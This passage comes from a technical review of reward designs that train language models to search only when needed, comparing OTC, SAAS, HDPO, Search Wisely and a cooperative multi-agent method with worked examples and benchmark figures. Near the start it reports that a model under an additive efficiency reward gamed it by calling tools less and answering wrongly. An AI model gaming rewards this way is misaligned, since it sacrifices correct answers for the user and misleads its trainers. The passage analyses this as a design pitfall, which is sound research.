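The same distortion remains on easy questions. If a model is right 95 percent of the time from memory and always right with a search, about 90 percent of groups contain only correct answers. In those groups, the rewards differ only by the penalty for searching, so even a tiny penalty discourages searching at full strength. The model may stop searching, even though a search would have prevented a wrong answer one time in twenty. Zeng and colleagues avoided this too, because their training algorithm discards groups in which every attempt is right.

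### OTC: the fewest calls that worked

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by an efficiency factor instead of subtracting a penalty for tool calls. They call the method OTC, for optimal tool calls. When they tried adding an efficiency reward, the model learned to get it by making fewer calls and answering incorrectly. Multiplying prevents this because a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model makes.

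The factor depends on $n$, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far, and $m$, the calls in the current attempt. For search, with at most four calls, it is

$$g = \begin{cases}\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+4}\right) & \text{if } n=0\\[2ex] \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n>0\end{cases}$$

If no correct attempt has used fewer than two searches, an attempt with two earns the full reward and one with four earns 0.87. In the group of four above, A was right without searching, so $n$ is 0, B earns 0.87 and C earns 0.59. C's advantage is −0.07, so training now slightly discourages its extra searches but still encourages B's single search.

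A lucky guess can set $n$ to zero, and it stays there because the researchers keep the lowest value seen. This does limited damage, because one search reduces the reward for a correct answer by 13 percent. If searching once gives the correct answer 90 percent of the time, it still earns a higher average reward than answering from memory, unless memory is right more than 78 percent of the time.

A 7B search model trained with the GRPO version of OTC answered 44.4 percent of Natural Questions correctly, using 0.99 searches per question. Search-R1, also trained with GRPO, answered 39.9 percent correctly, using 1.70 searches per question. On math problems with a code interpreter, the OTC model made about half as many calls as the comparison model, or fewer. On each AIME test, it solved either the same number of problems as the comparison model or one fewer.

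A model that averages about one search per question may be searching exactly once every time. A 3B model trained with another version of OTC, which uses the PPO algorithm, averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on all seven question sets, which ranged from simple trivia to questions that combine several facts. It seems to have learned to search once by habit rather than to decide when a search is needed. It also scored almost 5 points lower than Search-R1 on Natural Questions. The 7B model trained with GRPO looks more selective, averaging 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA and 1.22 on MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions take several steps.

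Wang and colleagues' measure of efficiency, tool productivity, would not reveal such a habit. It is the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, so it can rise while accuracy falls.

### SAAS: testing whether the model still needs to search

Tang and colleagues estimate need during training itself. In their method, SAAS, the current model makes one set of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled. The results decide which searches to penalise:

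- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search in a fully correct attempt costs a penalty.
- If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, only searches beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer cost a penalty.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

Repeating this test matters because the model can answer more questions without searching as training proceeds. In the researchers' preliminary run, the share of such questions rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300. When the researchers ran the test only once, before training, a 3B model averaged 42.8 percent accuracy over seven sets of questions, compared with 45.8 percent for the full method.

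SAAS also rewards the model only for its answers until its results stop improving, and then adds the penalty for searching. When the penalty applied from the start, the 3B model made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, but accuracy fell to 40.9 percent. A model that has not yet learned to search well gains little from searching, so an early penalty can stop it from ever learning to do so.

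The 7B version of SAAS averaged 48.7 percent accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, a rival method that rewards individual steps, averaged 49.8 percent with 2.19. SAAS was about a point less accurate on average but made less than half as many searches, though on Natural Questions the gap was 8 points. It still searched on 46 percent of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 83 percent for Search-R1.

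The rule for penalising every search ignores how well the attempts with search did. Suppose the model makes eight attempts without search and guesses right 20 percent of the time. It will get at least two right about half the time, and SAAS will then penalise searching even if a search would make the model right nine times in ten. But raising the threshold to three or four correct attempts lowered accuracy to between 43 and 44 percent.

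### HDPO: scoring accuracy and economy separately

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, object to putting correctness and calls into one reward at all. They work at Alibaba, where they trained Metis, a model that answers questions about images and can run Python code, search the web or search by image. Their argument starts from the advantage for a mixed reward. Let $\tilde R^{\text{acc}}$ be an attempt's accuracy reward minus the group average, $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ the spread of those rewards, and α the weight on economy. For a small α,

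$$A \approx \frac{\tilde R^{\text{acc}}}{\sigma_{\text{acc}}} + \text{a term proportional to } \alpha$$

A small weight therefore barely affects training, while a large one suppresses calls the model needs. The approximation holds only for groups that mix right and wrong answers. If every attempt is right, $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ is zero and even a tiny weight has its full effect, as shown above. Yan and colleagues trained on questions that the model got right only some of the time, so most of their groups were mixed.

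Their method, hierarchical decoupled policy optimization (HDPO), calculates an accuracy advantage by comparing all attempts and an efficiency advantage by comparing only the correct ones. The efficiency advantage uses a reward of $1/(T+1)$ for an attempt with $T$ calls, and is zero if fewer than two attempts are correct. Training adds the two losses, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.15 on efficiency. Few attempts are correct early in training, so the efficiency loss has little effect at first. Its effect grows as the model improves, without the separate stages that SAAS uses.

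In the group of four, the correct attempts A, B and C have economy advantages of 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. Their weighted totals are roughly 0.78, 0.54 and 0.42. These are close to the 0.74, 0.61 and 0.37 from a plain penalty of 0.05, so separating the two signals makes little difference in a group like this.

Metis's reported rate of tool use fell from 98 percent under ordinary GRPO to 2 percent, while accuracy rose on all five tests in the comparison. For example, accuracy rose from 79.2 to 82.0 percent on high-resolution images and from 51.0 to 54.1 percent on questions about scientific charts. Raising the economy weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five tests.

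But Yan and colleagues compared their method with GRPO that had no penalty for calls. They did not train a model on the same data with a single reward that combined answer correctness and a call penalty. Their results therefore show that rewarding fewer calls helped, but not that their method works better than a simple penalty.

The 2 percent rate also leaves it unclear whether Metis judges well when it needs a tool or now skips tools almost regardless of need. If the rate is the same across the tests, tools can account for at most 2 points of accuracy on any of them, and most of the improvement over the original model must come from better reasoning or from avoiding harmful calls. The paper gives examples of sensible calls, such as enlarging part of a crowded chart and looking up the width of a tomb chamber, but a few examples cannot show how often Metis skips a call it needs.

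### Search Wisely: rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues withhold the reward for a correct answer if the model seemed unsure while writing any of its search queries, instead of penalizing each search. An attempt that includes searches earns 1 only if the answer is right and the model gave every token in its queries a probability above 0.4. A correct attempt with no search also earns 1.

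They based this on the observation that attempts with more confident searches tend to be more accurate. Across four models and four sets of questions, the more confident attempts did better in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally well in the other six.

The method raised a 3B model's average accuracy on seven question sets from 30.9 percent with ordinary GRPO to 34.4 percent. Over-searching barely changed, falling from 21.1 to 19.9 percent of the steps with a search. Under-searching fell from 42.0 to 34.7 percent, but the researchers count every wrong step without a search as under-searching, whether or not a search would have helped, so some of that drop may just be better recall or reasoning.

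The threshold also indirectly penalizes extra searches. If each search has a 90 percent chance of passing, an attempt with one search passes 90 percent of the time and an attempt with four passes 66 percent of the time. But a needless search is not penalized if the model generates the query with high confidence, and a query may fail just because it contains an unusual name. When Wu and colleagues used this reward from the beginning of training, the model did not learn to search effectively, so they started from a trained Search-R1 model. As with SAAS, the restriction worked only after the model had learned to use the tool.

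### Learning to search by working in a group

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, have copies of a single model work together. One copy receives a question but has no tools, so it sends queries to two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper can search or rely on memory, with no instruction on when to search, and marks its reply as a firm answer or a guess. The first copy then gives a final answer, and the group receives a reward for its accuracy minus a small penalty for each search.

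Eisenstein and colleagues use a simplified game to explain why this can work. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the first and second helpers' chances of being right if they search, $\beta$ the chance of being right from a guess, and $c$ the charge for searching. The copy that asked trusts a searched answer over a guess, and picks at random if both helpers searched or both guessed. Each cell shows the first helper's expected reward, then the second's.

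| | Second helper searches | Second helper guesses |
|---|---|---|
| First helper searches | $\tfrac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}-c,\;\tfrac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}-c$ | $\alpha_1-c,\;\alpha_1$ |
| First helper guesses | $\alpha_2,\;\alpha_2-c$ | $\beta,\;\beta$ |

For a question about a film, searching Wikipedia might give an 80 percent chance of being right, searching PubMed 40 percent and guessing 30 percent, with a charge of 0.05 per search. The Wikipedia helper does better by searching, whatever the PubMed helper does. The PubMed helper then gets an expected reward of 0.80 by guessing and 0.55 by searching. The charge accounts for only 0.05 of that difference, and the other 0.20 comes from misleading the group with a confident answer from the wrong source. The charge can stay small because the incentive not to search comes mainly from the harm a poor search does.

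If both tools are about equally good, the game has two stable outcomes, one where the first helper searches and one where the second does, and the incentive no longer determines which helper should search. The method therefore needs tools that suit different questions.

The researchers sample 32 runs per question and group them by their sequence of actions, such as "ask, search, answer". They then train the model on the best run from the group with the highest average reward. A single lucky guess therefore counts for less than in OTC, because the other runs that guessed bring down the average.

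The researchers then tested the model alone. The table shows its score, with its search rate in brackets. The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Questions | Tool | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (medical) | PubMed | 57.7 (98%) | 56.8 (23%) |
| BioASQ (medical) | Wikipedia | 42.3 (97%) | 53.8 (18%) |
| PopQA (less popular subjects) | Wikipedia | 33.8 (100%) | 32.1 (48%) |
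| PopQA (less popular subjects) | PubMed | 11.2 (98%) | 23.5 (19%) |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 40.7 (98%) | 40.4 (21%) |
| EntityQuestions | Wikipedia | 52.1 (99%) | 43.4 (36%) |

With the right tool, the model made far fewer searches and kept nearly all of its score on the two kinds of question it had trained on. It gained more than 11 points when given the wrong tool, by answering most questions without it. It also did well on Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training.

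The model also searched too little on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about obscure facts that was also new to it. It lost about 0.14 correct answers on average for each search it skipped. The researchers had set the penalty for searching so low that it would only break ties, so most of the skipped searches would probably have increased the model's reward. A comparison model, trained directly to answer when its memory was right and to hedge when it was wrong, searched even less on these questions and scored 37.3.

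### What these rewards leave out

All these methods need a reference answer, and many of the questions people asked on Search Arena may not have one. Eisenstein and colleagues say they still want to try tasks without a checkable answer, and Wu and colleagues say that over-searching and under-searching need more study in open-ended research.

The rewards also can't teach a model that facts change. Both Tang et al. and Ma et al. trained their agents on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with questions whose reference answers are fixed. Such questions reward a model for trusting old memories, as outdated preference pairs do, and a penalty for searching strengthens the effect. To teach this, developers would need training questions whose answers change after the model's weights are fixed, and a search tool that returns current pages.

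Penalizing tool calls when the answer is correct also discourages searches whose only benefit is a source the user can check, such as the official guidance on a drug dose. OTC, SAAS and HDPO all give a correct answer a lower reward if the model ran such a search than if it answered from memory.

Adding a reward learned from human preferences, such as the rubrics that Lv and colleagues used for research reports, could cover open-ended questions and the wish for evidence. It would also bring in the reward model's bias toward answers that look researched, which GRPO can amplify. Suppose all four attempts at a question are right and equally good, two of them searched once, and each search lowers the reward by 0.05. If the preference reward adds a bonus of 0.04 for visible links, the attempts that searched get an advantage of −1. If the bonus is 0.06, they get +1, so a 0.02 change in the bonus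 would reverse what the model learns about searching on that question.
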